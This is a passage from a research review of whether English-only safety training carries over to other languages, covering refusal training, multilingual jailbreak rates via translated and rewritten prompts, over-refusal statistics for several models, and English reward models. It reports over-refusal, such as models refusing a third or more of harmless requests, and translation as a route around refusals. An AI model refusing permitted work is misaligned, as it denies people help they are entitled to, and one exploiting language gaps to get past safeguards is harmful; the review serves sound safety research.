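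The revival of old refusals can't be the whole explanation, because it should leave the retrained models no safer than Meta's original chat versions, and the 8B model ended up much safer. Meta's version gave harmful answers to 33.7% of requests in Slovenian (29.5% in a second table in the paper) and 34.6% in Latvian. After abliteration and English-only training, the rates were 2.1% and 6.2%. Leftover refusals could still have made the new training easier.

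The 70B results fit the revival explanation better. English-only training brought the average across the 11 other languages to 5.6%, compared with 3.0% for Meta's chat version. In Slovenian, the figures were 19.8% and 7.4%, respectively.

The 8B comparison may reflect more than a difference in refusals, because the paper's footnote links to a community-made model, NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated, as the starting point. It may differ from Meta's chat version in other ways. For instance, it answered only 74% of Slovak requests in Slovak, whereas Meta's version almost always did.

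A bigger worry is over-refusal. Every training question in RefusEU is harmful and every preferred answer is a refusal, as in the Singlish training that left Lim and colleagues' model refusing most harmless prompts. Krasnodębska and colleagues didn't measure refusals of harmless requests. They found that general knowledge held up well, but on everyday tasks such as rephrasing a text, the 8B model's answers became less correct in the low-resource languages. Attack success could have fallen partly because the models refuse too readily, or because they have become less able to help with any request, harmful or not.

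In a later test, Neuwinger and colleagues ran MultiJail on a public, RefusEU-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave harmful answers to at most 0.1% of prompts on average in every group of languages, including the group with Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which RefusEU doesn't cover. Again, this could be excellent generalisation or blanket refusal, and the result alone can't show which. It is also not a test of English-only training, since the table doesn't identify the mix of training languages.

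The RefusEU test questions were also very similar to the training questions, since the same procedure generated both, in the same categories and styles. The two classifiers that filtered the training data also graded the test answers. A real attacker would be less predictable, but the 8B models also did well on toxicity prompts from other sources, which suggests they learned more than the style of the dataset.

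### Supervised fine-tuning in English and Italian

*AI Safety Lost in Translation* (Wu and Brandao, 2026) compared English-only SFT with SFT in both English and Italian, using small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. Most of these models were less safe in Italian before SFT. English-only SFT sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian, and it made some models worse.

The failure in Italian is more surprising than the one in Hausa, because Italian is a major European language with plenty of text online. In RefusEU, by contrast, English-only DPO cut attack success in Italian from 64.3% to 2.9% in the 8B model and from 66.7% to 3.7% in the 70B model.

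The bilingual runs suggest that SFT was a large part of the problem. Wu and Brandao found that bilingual SFT repeatedly did worse than other methods, while changing the prompt was generally effective. *The Language Barrier* also found that adding data in the target languages helped less than hoped. In both studies, English-only and multilingual training were disappointing. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that SFT also failed to detoxify models across languages, whereas DPO on the same prompts worked.

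This pattern comes from studies that used different data and models, and no study here compared DPO and SFT on the same English refusal data. It therefore can't prove that DPO transfers refusals better than SFT.

Safety can also fail on a single topic in a single language. In *LLMs Lost in Translation*, Friedrich et al. (2025) tested ten models and found that Llama 3.2 was often unsafe on questions about tax crime in Italian but safe on them in the other languages. An average over topics could easily hide a failure like this.

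### The gap in released models

Many more measurements exist for finished models than for controlled training experiments. They vary enormously, even between models of similar age:

- In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026), Llama 3.2 1B gave unsafe answers to 6 of 313 harmful prompts in English, 61 in Chinese and 179 in Bengali. For the 3B version the Bengali figure was 110.
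- Krasnodębska and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 6.7% of requests in English and 23.4% in Slovenian. For the 14B version the figures were 3.1% and 5.1%.
- In the same test, Mistral Nemo had a high rate in English as well as in Slovenian, at 37.6% and 42.5%, but a much lower one in German, at 11.4%.

Neuwinger and colleagues ran the broadest recent test. They took 200 English requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and had a model replace the words that made each request harmful with labelled blanks. For example, a request to make a particular drug would become a request to make an "illicit substance". Without those words the sentence is harmless, so a safety-trained model will translate it. The model then filled the blanks in the target language in several different ways.

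They also put the English requests through the same process without translating them. This gives a fairer baseline than the original requests, because the rewriting alone can change how often a model complies. The table's last column shows over-refusal, which they measured by filling the same blanks with harmless words.

| Model | Original English | Rewritten English | Translated | Harmless requests refused |
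|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 25.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 8.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 5.3% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Qwen3.5-27B did best overall, since it rarely helped with harmful requests in any language and rarely refused harmless ones. On a second set of prompts, built from the WildGuardMix dataset, it was just as safe but refused 17% of harmless requests. GPT-OSS-20B was equally hard to misuse, but refused about a third of harmless requests in the first test and 45% in the second. (The judge in these tests was a model from the same family, so its results deserve a little extra caution. Krasnodębska and colleagues also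 found GPT-OSS-20B very safe, though, with rates below 2% in all 12 of their languages.)

Olmo-3.1-32B has the largest gap. Its English results are nearly perfect, but it gave a harmful answer to at least one translated version of each of the 200 requests. Each request had roughly 870 versions, which gave an attacker many chances to succeed. Even so, for more than half of the requests, Qwen3.5-27B gave no harmful answer to any version.

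Old test prompts also show a gap, though a smaller one. On MultiJail, Neuwinger and colleagues measured rates of 0.6% in English and 7.2% on average in the other languages for Olmo-3-7B, and 1.6% and 3.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

### What does Olmo's gap say about transfer?

Olmo's results can't simply stand in for those of an English-only experiment, although its published weights, training data and code make it look like a natural case for studying English-only training. Part of its safety data was certainly English. Neuwinger and colleagues reused Dolci, the instruction data for Olmo 3, and had to remove examples that came from WildGuardMix, whose prompts they treat as English originals. But this doesn't establish that all of Olmo's safety data was English.

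The over-refusal figures suggest that refusal as a whole is weaker outside English. The smaller Olmo-3-7B gave harmful answers to 1.3% of the rewritten English requests and 21.5% of the translated ones. It also refused fewer harmless requests in other languages (2.7%, against 10.3% in English). If it had simply understood other languages poorly, it might have confused harmful and harmless requests, and so refused more harmless ones as well as answering more harmful ones.

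Olmo-3.1-32B shows the same pattern from one language to another:

| Olmo-3.1-32B | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| French | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| Chinese | 3.0% | 13.1% |
| Greek | 24.4% | 1.3% |
| Hungarian | 21.9% | 0.5% |
| Bengali | 25.1% | 1.5% |

In French and Chinese, the model is nearly as cautious as in English, but in Greek and Hungarian it rarely refuses harmless requests and often helps with harmful ones. One would expect this if the tendency to refuse had carried over to some languages and not others.

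Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, was more cautious outside English. It refused 0.7% of harmless requests in English but 7.7% on average across languages, and it was less likely to give harmful answers after translation. So models are not always more permissive outside English, and a negative language gap can come from excess caution.

Lack of language ability is not the main reason for Olmo's gap either. When Neuwinger and colleagues gave Olmo-3-7B further safety training in 44 languages, its average attack success rate fell from 21.5% to 2.9%. The model could evidently recognise harmful requests in these languages well enough to learn to refuse them. (The cost was high, as refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 19.8%.)

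Even so, the gap doesn't show when the difference arose. Neuwinger and colleagues also tested Olmo-3-7B after its developers' SFT but before the later stages of training. At that point it gave harmful answers to 0.0% of the WildGuardMix requests in English and 5.6% in other languages, compared with 2.2% and 15.1% in the final model. Over the same period, refusals of harmless requests fell from 45.5% to 12.9% in English and from 12.0% to 3.1% in other languages.

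The later training seems to have made the model less inclined to refuse. This did little harm in English, because the model had refused so much to begin with. Its refusals in other languages were weaker from the start, and it lost many of the useful ones. If this is right, part of Olmo's gap comes from later training weakening refusals that had transferred. The evidence is mixed, however, because on MultiJail the average rate outside English fell slightly over the same stages, from 8.3% to 7.2%. The English WildGuardMix results may also overstate Olmo's performance, since it trained on examples from that dataset.

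The absence of a gap is just as ambiguous. Qwen's developers have released its weights but not its training data, so we can't tell whether its good results come from transfer. Testing released models is useful for measuring how well users are protected, but it provides poor evidence about what English-only training can do.

### How much depends on the judge and the prompts?

Neuwinger and colleagues checked their judge by having two other models regrade 5,000 answers from versions of Apertus-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The judges mostly agreed on refusals of harmless requests. They agreed less on whether answers were harmful. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.40 between the original judge and one of the others, and 0.46 with the second. The original judge was much stricter, counting answers as harmful if they complied in part or gave information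 that also has legitimate uses.

A strict judge raises the rates in all languages, and the gap between languages often, though not always, stayed about the same from one judge to another. For Apertus-8B on HarmBench, translated requests succeeded more often than English ones by 4.1 points with the original judge and 3.5 with a second, but less often by 1.6 points with the third. For Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuardMix, the estimated gap ranged from −2.8 to +4.0 points.

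A gap of a few points may therefore depend on the choice of judge, and this caveat applies to most of the models in the table above. Olmo was not included in this check. Its gap of about 13 points is larger than any of these discrepancies, but its exact size is uncertain.

Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lost in Translation?* that translating prompts leaves some harms almost intact but changes others. A request for bomb-making instructions means much the same after translation, but a request for propaganda may be for material praising a movement unknown in the target country.

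Neuwinger and colleagues therefore made more prompts by filling the blanks with local groups, events and institutions. With most models, these prompts succeeded less often than plain translations, even though English safety training is unlikely to cover such local details. The success rate fell from 5.3% to 2.6% in Llama-3.3-70B and from 13.0% to 6.0% in Apertus-70B, but rose from 10.1% to 12.2% in Apertus-8B and from 21.9% to 27.3% in Olmo-3-7B.

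The local prompts also differed in wording, because the model could rephrase a request to suit the local name. To isolate the effect of the name, the team made a version with the wording fixed and tested it on Apertus-8B and Olmo-3.1-32B. Local and generic prompts then succeeded about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that succeeded with either kind of prompt succeeded with both. Of those that succeeded with only one kind, about 45% succeeded only with local names.

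Neuwinger and colleagues take this as evidence that local prompts expose failures that translated prompts don't, so a developer who tests only translated prompts will overlook some weaknesses. That is very likely true, but the overlap figure probably overstates how much the local content matters. Models often refuse a request with one filling and comply with another, even when both fillings are generic, so two sets of generic prompts wouldn't overlap completely either. The overlap between two such sets would be the right baseline.

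None of the English-only training experiments used local prompts. The RefusEU questions were written in each language, but they covered the same list of crimes in all of them. So there is no before-and-after evidence on whether English refusal training makes models refuse requests involving harms that exist only in a particular culture.

### Does detoxification really transfer better than refusal?

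In 2024, Li and colleagues contrasted their detoxification results with the poor record of refusal training. The RefusEU results make that contrast much less convincing. English-only DPO removed 95% and 92% of harmful answers in the two refusal models, measured in languages other than English. In Li and colleagues' six detoxification models, it removed between 59% and 92% of toxicity, measured in languages including English.

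These figures don't show that refusal transfers better, because the experiments differ in too many ways. The refusal models started as chat models with their refusals removed, while most of the detoxification models started as base models. The refusal models were also trained and tested on the same kind of question, while the detoxification models were trained on continuations of Wikipedia passages but tested on continuing hostile sentences.

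The measures also differ. Attack success counts one answer per request, but toxicity probability counts a prompt if any of 25 continuations is toxic, which makes it harder to reduce. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, the fall in Aya-23 from 56.8% to 23.2% of prompts would correspond to a fall from about 3.3% to 1.05% of continuations, a reduction of 68% rather than 59%. This conversion is rough because real prompts vary a lot, but it shows that part of the difference comes from the way of counting.

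The choice of languages matters even more. Perspective API, which scored the detoxification experiments, supports seven of the eleven other languages in RefusEU: German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish and Czech. It doesn't support Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian or Latvian. Splitting the RefusEU results along this line gives:

| Languages | Model | Before | After English only | Harm removed |
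|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven that Perspective API supports | 8B | 60.2% | 2.0% | 97% |
| Seven that Perspective API supports | 70B | 68.7% | 1.8% | 97% |
| Four that it doesn't support | 8B | 54.0% | 3.8% | 93% |
| Four that it doesn't support | 70B | 63.3% | 12.3% | 81% |

English-only refusal training thus fails mainly in languages where nobody has tested English-only detoxification in the same way. If Krasnodębska and colleagues had tested only the languages that Perspective API supports, they would have found almost complete transfer in both models. A toxicity scorer for Slovenian might well reveal detoxification failures there too.

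The older refusal results involve even more distant languages, such as Igbo and Kamba, and a different training method. *The Language Barrier* and Li and colleagues both used Llama 2 7B. Li and colleagues found that English DPO cut the model's toxicity probability by 61% in 17 high- and mid-resource languages. *The Language Barrier* found that SFT on refusals and other safe answers cut its harmful rate by only 26% in five high-resource languages, even with training data in all of them. So the weak refusal results in 2024 probably had a lot to do with the training, not just with transfer.

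Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested their refusal-trained 8B models on toxicity prompts, which comes closest to a direct comparison. On RTP-LX, the set of provocative sentence openings from the detoxification experiments, English-only refusal training lowered the share of harmful answers in the other 11 languages from 19.0% to 1.0%, and the balanced mix lowered it to 2.4%. On *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, which covers seven of those languages, English-only training lowered the share from 19.2% to 3.4%, about the same as the balanced mix.

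In this model, English refusal training worked about as well across languages against toxicity as against dangerous requests. It removed 95% of the harm on both RTP-LX and the RefusEU test, and 82% on *PolygloToxicityPrompts*. These figures are based on the share of answers that safety classifiers judged harmful, so they can't be compared directly with Perspective API scores. A model trained only to avoid abusive language, rather than to refuse requests, could also behave differently.

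The evidence so far gives no good reason to think that detoxification transfers better than refusal in the languages where both have been tested with DPO. But all the RefusEU languages are European and use the Latin alphabet. For Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Korean, there are results for toxicity before and after English-only DPO but none for refusal. For African languages, there are none for either.

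## Can a reward model trained on English judge answers in other languages?

A reward model trained on English can generally judge answers in other widely used languages. English reward models have helped produce better summaries in five other languages, and on safety questions in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese they have picked the better of two answers more than 80% of the time. In languages with very little text online, the few available measurements show accuracy close to chance. Nobody seems to have used an English reward model to train a model in another language and then measured how many harmful requests the trained model answers, so any conclusion about safety rests on tests of output quality and of how well reward models rank answers.

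### How English scores steer answers in another language

A reward model usually starts as a multilingual language model. The developer replaces the part that predicts the next word fragment with one that outputs a single number, then trains the model on human judgments of English answers. The resulting model can also score a Turkish answer, but the score may not be meaningful.

Best-of-n selection is the simplest way to use the scores. The language model, π₀, writes n answers to a Turkish prompt x, and the user gets the one that the English reward model, r, scores highest:

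y* = the answer yᵢ with the highest r(x, yᵢ), where y₁, …, yₙ are samples from π₀(y | x)

This leaves the model's weights unchanged and can only choose among answers the model already writes. If a model refuses a dangerous request 1% of the time, a batch of 64 independent answers has a 47% chance of containing a refusal. If it refuses 5% of the time, the chance is 96%.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights instead. The model in training, π, writes Turkish answers, and each update aims to raise the average value of

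r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The second term penalizes drifting from the starting model. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start loses 0.23 points. The penalty matters more when the reward model was trained on a language other than Turkish, because it might give a high score to strange Turkish.

DPO needs no separate reward model, but developers can still use one to decide which answer in each pair to prefer.

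### Summaries and conversations

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, tried both methods. For summarization, they trained a separate reward model on human ratings in each of six languages (German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese), then used each model on summaries in all six. They did the same for dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian. In the main experiments, the starting model had already learned the task from examples in the target language, so only the reward model came from a different language.

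The win rate is how often a judge preferred the new answer to one from the starting model. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. The table shows win rates for the best of 64 summaries, with PaLM-2-L, a large Google model, as the judge.

| Language of the summaries | Reward model trained in that language | English reward model | Reward model trained on translated English data |
|---|---|---|---|
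| German | 52.3% | 56.4% | 47.9% |
| Spanish | 62.4% | 66.1% | 63.3% |
| Russian | 63.6% | 70.7% | 64.9% |
| Turkish | 60.4% | 67.2% | 64.5% |
| Vietnamese | 58.0% | 63.1% | 53.1% |

The English reward model did best in every row. Across all 30 pairings of different languages, direct transfer averaged 58.8%, compared with 57.5% for reward models trained on machine-translated ratings. The difference was larger, about six points, when English was the source.

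The human evaluation was smaller and less clear-cut. The paper's abstract mentions human win rates above 70%, but the only pairing to reach that level tested transfer from Spanish to English, with a Spanish reward model choosing English dialogue and winning 71.4% of the time. The English reward model choosing Spanish dialogue won 52.0% of the time, whereas PaLM-2-L had judged its win rate to be 65.0%. With 100 comparisons per pairing, the margin of error is roughly ten points, so 52.0% isn't evidence of an improvement. The Spanish reward model won 56.4% on the same task. For Spanish summaries, people preferred the English reward model's choices to the starting model's 67.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the Spanish reward model.

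Reinforcement learning also helped, though the English reward model no longer outperformed the same-language ones. With GPT-4 as the judge, it averaged 58.4% across the five other languages, compared with 58.5% for the same-language reward models. Russian gained least, at about 52% with either reward model. Training had barely changed the Russian model, so its result is weak evidence about the quality of the reward models' scores.

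Wu and colleagues' ratings covered the quality of summaries and people's general preferences between chat answers. The evaluation did not test safety or count harmful outputs.

### Why would a foreign reward model do better?

Wu and colleagues suggest that an English reward model is harder to overfit to when training a language model in another language. Suppose raters of Spanish summaries happened to like several that contained a certain phrase. A Spanish reward model may learn to reward the phrase itself, and a Spanish language model can then earn high scores by using it. An English reward model will have similar quirks, but they involve English words that rarely appear in Spanish summaries. What it learned about quality in general is more likely to carry over.

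As evidence for this hypothesis, the paper reports that reward models trained on translated English ratings did worse than the English original, although both learned from the same judgments. Translation errors could also explain that result. The paper also reports that foreign reward models beat same-language ones less often when the judge was a reward model trained in the target language, which would probably share the same-language model's quirks.

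For the third piece of evidence, the team tried to predict each reward model's scores using only how often each word appeared in a summary. These word counts explained slightly more of the variation when a reward model scored its own language (R² of 0.65) than when it scored a foreign one (0.63). This is very weak evidence that reward models rely less on vocabulary when scoring a foreign language. The 0.02 gap could easily be noise, and the paper gives no margin of error for it. Word counts also explained almost two thirds of the variation in both cases, so the models seem to have relied on vocabulary nearly as much when scoring a foreign language. Some words may also be legitimate signs of a good summary.

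Having more data is a simpler explanation for the English reward model's advantage, but at most a partial one. The English model had 14,031 rated summaries, against 7,679 to 8,741 in each other language, but the German reward model, with 8,389, also beat the same-language ones in Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. A better test would be to train a second Spanish reward model on ratings from a different source, which would keep the language the same but change the model's quirks.

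On held-out human ratings, the English reward model was less accurate than the same-language one in four of the five languages. In Turkish, it was right 66.5% of the time, against 73.2% for the Turkish model, yet using it produced better Turkish summaries. A reward model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful it will be, at least when the differences are this small.

### Reward models that did learn about safety

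In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) come closest to testing safety directly. They collected about 86,000 English preference pairs from five datasets, two of which (SafeRLHF and WildGuard) contain harmful and harmless answers. They machine-translated the pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, trained a separate reward model on each version, and tested all the models on translations of RewardBench.

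RewardBench is a standard English test that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Its safety category includes dangerous requests, where a refusal should score higher, and harmless requests that sound dangerous, where a helpful answer should score higher. The table gives accuracy in that category, first for the reward model trained on translated data and then for the English one.

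| Test language | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 88.0% → 89.3% | 84.8% → 88.3% | 89.9% → 91.4% |
| Italian | 88.5% → 88.7% | 85.7% → 88.4% | 87.9% → 89.6% |
| Korean | 80.9% → 84.3% | 80.9% → 85.4% | 84.8% → 87.9% |
| Chinese | 81.2% → 82.6% | 81.8% → 84.3% | 84.8% → 85.7% |

The English reward model won all twelve comparisons. Its scores were also close to its English scores, which were 90.2%, 87.3% and 90.3% for the three models. The largest drop was 7.6 points, for Llama in Chinese.

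These results favor English training, but the other reward models were trained on machine translations, so the comparison only shows that the English data worked better than translations of it. Safety data written by Korean speakers might have worked better than either. The English-trained reward models also did worse on some measures. On ordinary chat in Chinese, the English-trained Llama model scored 54.7%, barely above guessing, while the version trained on Chinese translations scored 68.7%. With the 7B model, the Spanish-trained version had a higher average across all categories in Spanish.

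Hong and colleagues explain the advantage of English by how little the training disturbed the base model. They gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and took the final internal vector for each. They then asked how far the five vectors had collapsed onto a single direction, using the ratio

f = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅)

where the s values are the singular values of the five vectors stacked into a matrix, and s₁ is the largest. If all five vectors are identical, f is 1. If they are equally long and at right angles to one another, f is 0.2. English training left f closest to its value in the original model, and Korean training raised it the most.

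The argument is that training can hurt transfer by making the vectors more similar, though one might expect similarity to help. The original model already represents each language in useful detail, on this account, and the training loses some of it. The safety scores fit this reasonably well, since the English reward model's lead was largest in Korean for all three models. But the Korean translations may also have been the worst, and noisy training data could both make the vectors more similar and lower accuracy. A fairer experiment would start from preference data written in Korean and translate it into English.

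The team also used the reward models to train Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen generated four answers to each prompt in the target language, the reward model picked the best and worst, and the team trained Qwen on those pairs with DPO. With the English reward model, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose in all four languages, by up to 9.3 points in Spanish. Reward models trained on translated data did no better in any of them. This test again measured general instruction-following, so it doesn't show whether the good safety rankings would have made the model safer.

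Two other experiments show how much results vary. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) derived scores from a language model trained on English preferences. On average across English and four other European languages, these scores were more accurate than those of a reward model trained on real multilingual preferences. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) found much weaker transfer on forum answers translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. English-trained reward models were right 57% to 68% of the time, compared with 51% to 60% for the base model.

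### How far does this extend to other languages?

In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages, with 736 safety pairs in each. Among the ten best models overall, safety accuracy was on average just under six points lower in these languages than in English. The drop was 3.2 points for GPT-4 Turbo, which was prompted to act as a judge, and 11.7 points for a purpose-built reward model based on Qwen 2 7B. One model, Llama 3 70B, scored 2.9 points higher outside English. As with released chat models, the effect of English-only training can't be isolated from these figures.

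All 23 languages are fairly well resourced, and the least resourced include Greek, Hebrew and Ukrainian. *The Language Barrier* also tested lower-resource languages, such as Hausa and Igbo, and found that the reward model behind its disappointing RLHF results was only 49.4% accurate in them, compared with 63.3% in high-resource languages. RLHF in the low-resource languages was therefore optimizing a score that was no better than chance. Adding training pairs designed to sharpen the contrast between answers raised low-resource accuracy only to 49.9%.

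The study used translated data in all ten languages for both its multilingual SFT and that reward model, so English-only training can't explain the reward model's failure. Llama 2 7B is old, but newer models have the same difficulty in some languages.

In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) used a public reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B to score safe and unsafe answers in English, Hindi and Bodo, a language spoken mainly in north-eastern India. The scores of safe and unsafe answers were clearly separate in English and Hindi but overlapped heavily in Bodo. For a question about hotwiring cars, the unsafe answer in Bodo scored −2.45 and the safe one −3.64. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this 1.19-point gap implies a 77% chance that a human judge would prefer the unsafe answer.

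Ghosal and colleagues also point out that the studies by Wu's and Hong's teams, the main evidence for English reward models, covered mostly well-resourced languages. Their remedy is to put a few labelled examples, including some from related languages such as Hindi, before the answer to be scored. On general preference data, this raised accuracy in Bodo by almost 13 points for a Llama 3.2 3B reward model, and in Santali, another Indian language, by 24 points for the 8B one. So these models can judge answers in such languages better than their scores without examples suggest.

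Developers of newer multilingual judges tend not to rely on English alone. *mR3* (2025) trained reward models for 72 languages, on the grounds that existing ones still do worse outside English. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a safety classifier, which labels a text as safe or unsafe instead of comparing two answers. They grouped 100 languages by how similarly a multilingual model represents them, then trained on 13 drawn from the different groups. They reasoned that transfer works less well for low-resource languages distant from the training data, so a classifier needs a training language near each of them.

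### When only the training prompts are English

A developer might have a reward model that works in many languages but collect prompts only in English. The reward model then scores only English answers, so answers in other languages can change only through the weights that the languages share.

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, using Aya 23 8B and a Cohere reward model that agreed with GPT-4 Turbo about 87% of the time across 23 languages. They measured how much more often the trained model won than lost against the original Aya 23. After training on 50,000 English prompts, this margin was +7.3 points in the other 22 languages with reinforcement learning and +2.0 with DPO. With the same number of prompts spread over five languages, the margin in the 18 languages not used in training was +19.4 with reinforcement learning and +3.8 with DPO.

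English-only training therefore helped, but training on the five languages helped far more, even in languages outside those five. Part of the reason may be how the team made the data. In languages other than English, one answer in each pair was a machine translation, and the reward model ranked it lower 91% of the time. The multilingual pairs thus taught the model to avoid stilted, translated-sounding text, which English pairs could hardly do. The gap between English-only and multilingual training might be smaller for safety, because harmful content is a different kind of fault and English examples of it are easy to find, but Dang and colleagues measured only general quality.

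### From better answers to safer ones

These results can extend to harm only if the English training data includes harmful answers that people marked down. Hong and colleagues' data included such answers, but Wu and colleagues' summaries probably taught a reward model nothing about bomb-making. A reward model trained only on helpfulness could score a detailed harmful answer higher than a refusal.

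The reward model must also recognise harm in the target language, which takes more than understanding the topic. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined the internal activity of language models given harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In most cases these prompts produced less than 10% of the refusal signal that English prompts did, even though literal translations and locally adapted versions of a prompt had very similar internal representations. The study examined models that answer requests, but reward models are built from the same kind of model and could well have the same weakness.

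*MPO* (2025) gives a related reason to trust a model's judgments more in its dominant language than in its weaker ones. It trains a model so that the gap between its scores for safe and unsafe answers in each language matches the gap in its dominant language. When the researchers used the target language's own gap as the goal instead, safety barely improved.

In summarization, an occasional bad choice has little effect on the results because they are averaged. With harmful requests, rare errors matter more, because best-of-n selection picks the highest-scoring answer and so favors any harmful answer that the reward model overrates. Suppose that half of 64 sampled answers are harmful, and that each harmful answer has an independent 1% chance of scoring above every safe one. The reward model would rank 99% of harmful–safe pairs correctly, but it would still put a harmful answer on top for more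 than a quarter of requests. The accuracies in Hong and colleagues' safety tests were lower, between 82% and 92%. Real errors are not independent, so the true failure rate could be much lower or higher, but a good pairwise score is not enough to establish safety.

Reinforcement learning can exploit the same errors. In Dang and colleagues' largest run, with 230,000 prompts in 23 languages, performance fell sharply after half a pass through the data. They suspect, but did not test, that the model had found languages and prompts where the reward model gave high scores to poor answers.

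Finally, harm has to mean roughly the same thing in both languages. Wu and colleagues explicitly assume that a good English answer should still be good after translation into Spanish, but they expect transfer to weaken where culture matters. Local slurs and rumours are the clearest problem, because English raters have never marked them down, so an English reward model has no examples to generalise from.

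Translated benchmarks can't reveal this failure, and Gureja and colleagues say theirs doesn't explicitly test cultural preferences. When native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish checked it, most of the disagreements came from safety items where the annotator had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The team treated these as annotation errors, discussed them with the annotators and updated the labels, which raised agreement from 80–87% to 94–98%. Some probably were errors, but one disputed Indonesian item is a question about how to prepare valerian root or kava for anxiety, and reasonable people could differ on whether a model should refuse to answer it. High accuracy on such a benchmark therefore partly reflects agreement with the English original.

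In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of more than 5,000 examples from unsafe web content in Singapore. It covers Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, with translations meant to preserve how offensive the original was. None of the experiments with English reward models used a similar dataset, so the models' accuracy on this kind of harmful content is unknown.

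## Which languages gain most, and can this be predicted?

Romance and Germanic languages have mostly gained more from English-only detoxification than Hindi, Korean and Arabic. The ranking of languages is much less regular for refusal. In some models, the gain is related to how much text a language has online and to how similar the model's internal representations of that language are to those of English. Neither factor reliably predicts how much a particular language will gain.

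### The candidate predictors

The obvious candidate for predicting a language's gain is how much text in that language the model saw before safety training. Developers rarely publish this, so Neplenbroek and colleagues instead used each language's share of a July 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

A second candidate is vocabulary shared with English, since related languages often use the same word fragments. Neplenbroek and colleagues split a set of translated sentences into fragments and calculated

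overlap = fragments that occur in both languages / fragments that occur in either

If the English sentences contained 20,000 different fragments and the German ones 18,000, with 8,000 in common, the overlap would be 8,000 out of 30,000 distinct fragments in total, or 0.27. A language in another script shares few fragments with English, so this measure also reflects much of the effect of script.

The team measured how closely each language is related to English using URIEL, a database that describes the family, location and grammar of each language as lists of numbers. They compared each list with the English one using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

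The last candidate predictor is whether the model's internal representations of a sentence and its English translation are similar. Unlike language family or location, this depends on the model as well as the language.

### The sentence-retrieval test

Li and colleagues measured this internal similarity by testing whether a sentence's representation could be used to find its English translation. For Korean, the test works like this:

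1. Take 200 toxic prompts that exist in both English and Korean.
2. Run every prompt through the model and record, at one layer, the list of numbers that represents the sentence.
3. For each Korean prompt, find the English prompt with the closest representation.
4. Count a success if that prompt is the translation. Guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time.
5. Repeat for every layer and average the success rates.

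Languages with higher retrieval accuracy tended to have a larger percentage fall in expected maximum toxicity after English DPO. In mGPT the correlation was 0.73, so retrieval accuracy accounts for about half of the variation between languages (0.73² = 0.53). The correlation was 0.59 for BLOOM-1.7B, 0.66 for BLOOM-7.1B and 0.78 for Llama 2.

In mGPT, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French had both the highest retrieval accuracy and the largest falls in toxicity. The smallest falls were in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. Czech uses the Latin alphabet and belongs to the same broad language family as English, so its small fall suggests that the amount of text matters rather than script or ancestry, though this is evidence from only one language.

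### An incomplete replication

Neplenbroek and colleagues tested all the candidate predictors on newer models. The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and the change in toxicity after English DPO. A negative correlation means that toxicity fell more in languages that scored higher on the predictor.

| Model | Share of web text | Sentence similarity | Shared fragments | Family | Location | Grammar |
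|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | −0.12 | −0.28 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.29 | −0.01 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.24 | −0.30 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | −0.30 | −0.22 | −0.14 | −0.12 | −0.14 | −0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B, raw | −0.60 | −0.67 | −0.59 | −0.31 | −0.46 | −0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.29 | −0.28 | −0.36 | −0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, raw | −0.44 | 0.08 | 0.14 | −0.19 | 0.15 | −0.09 |

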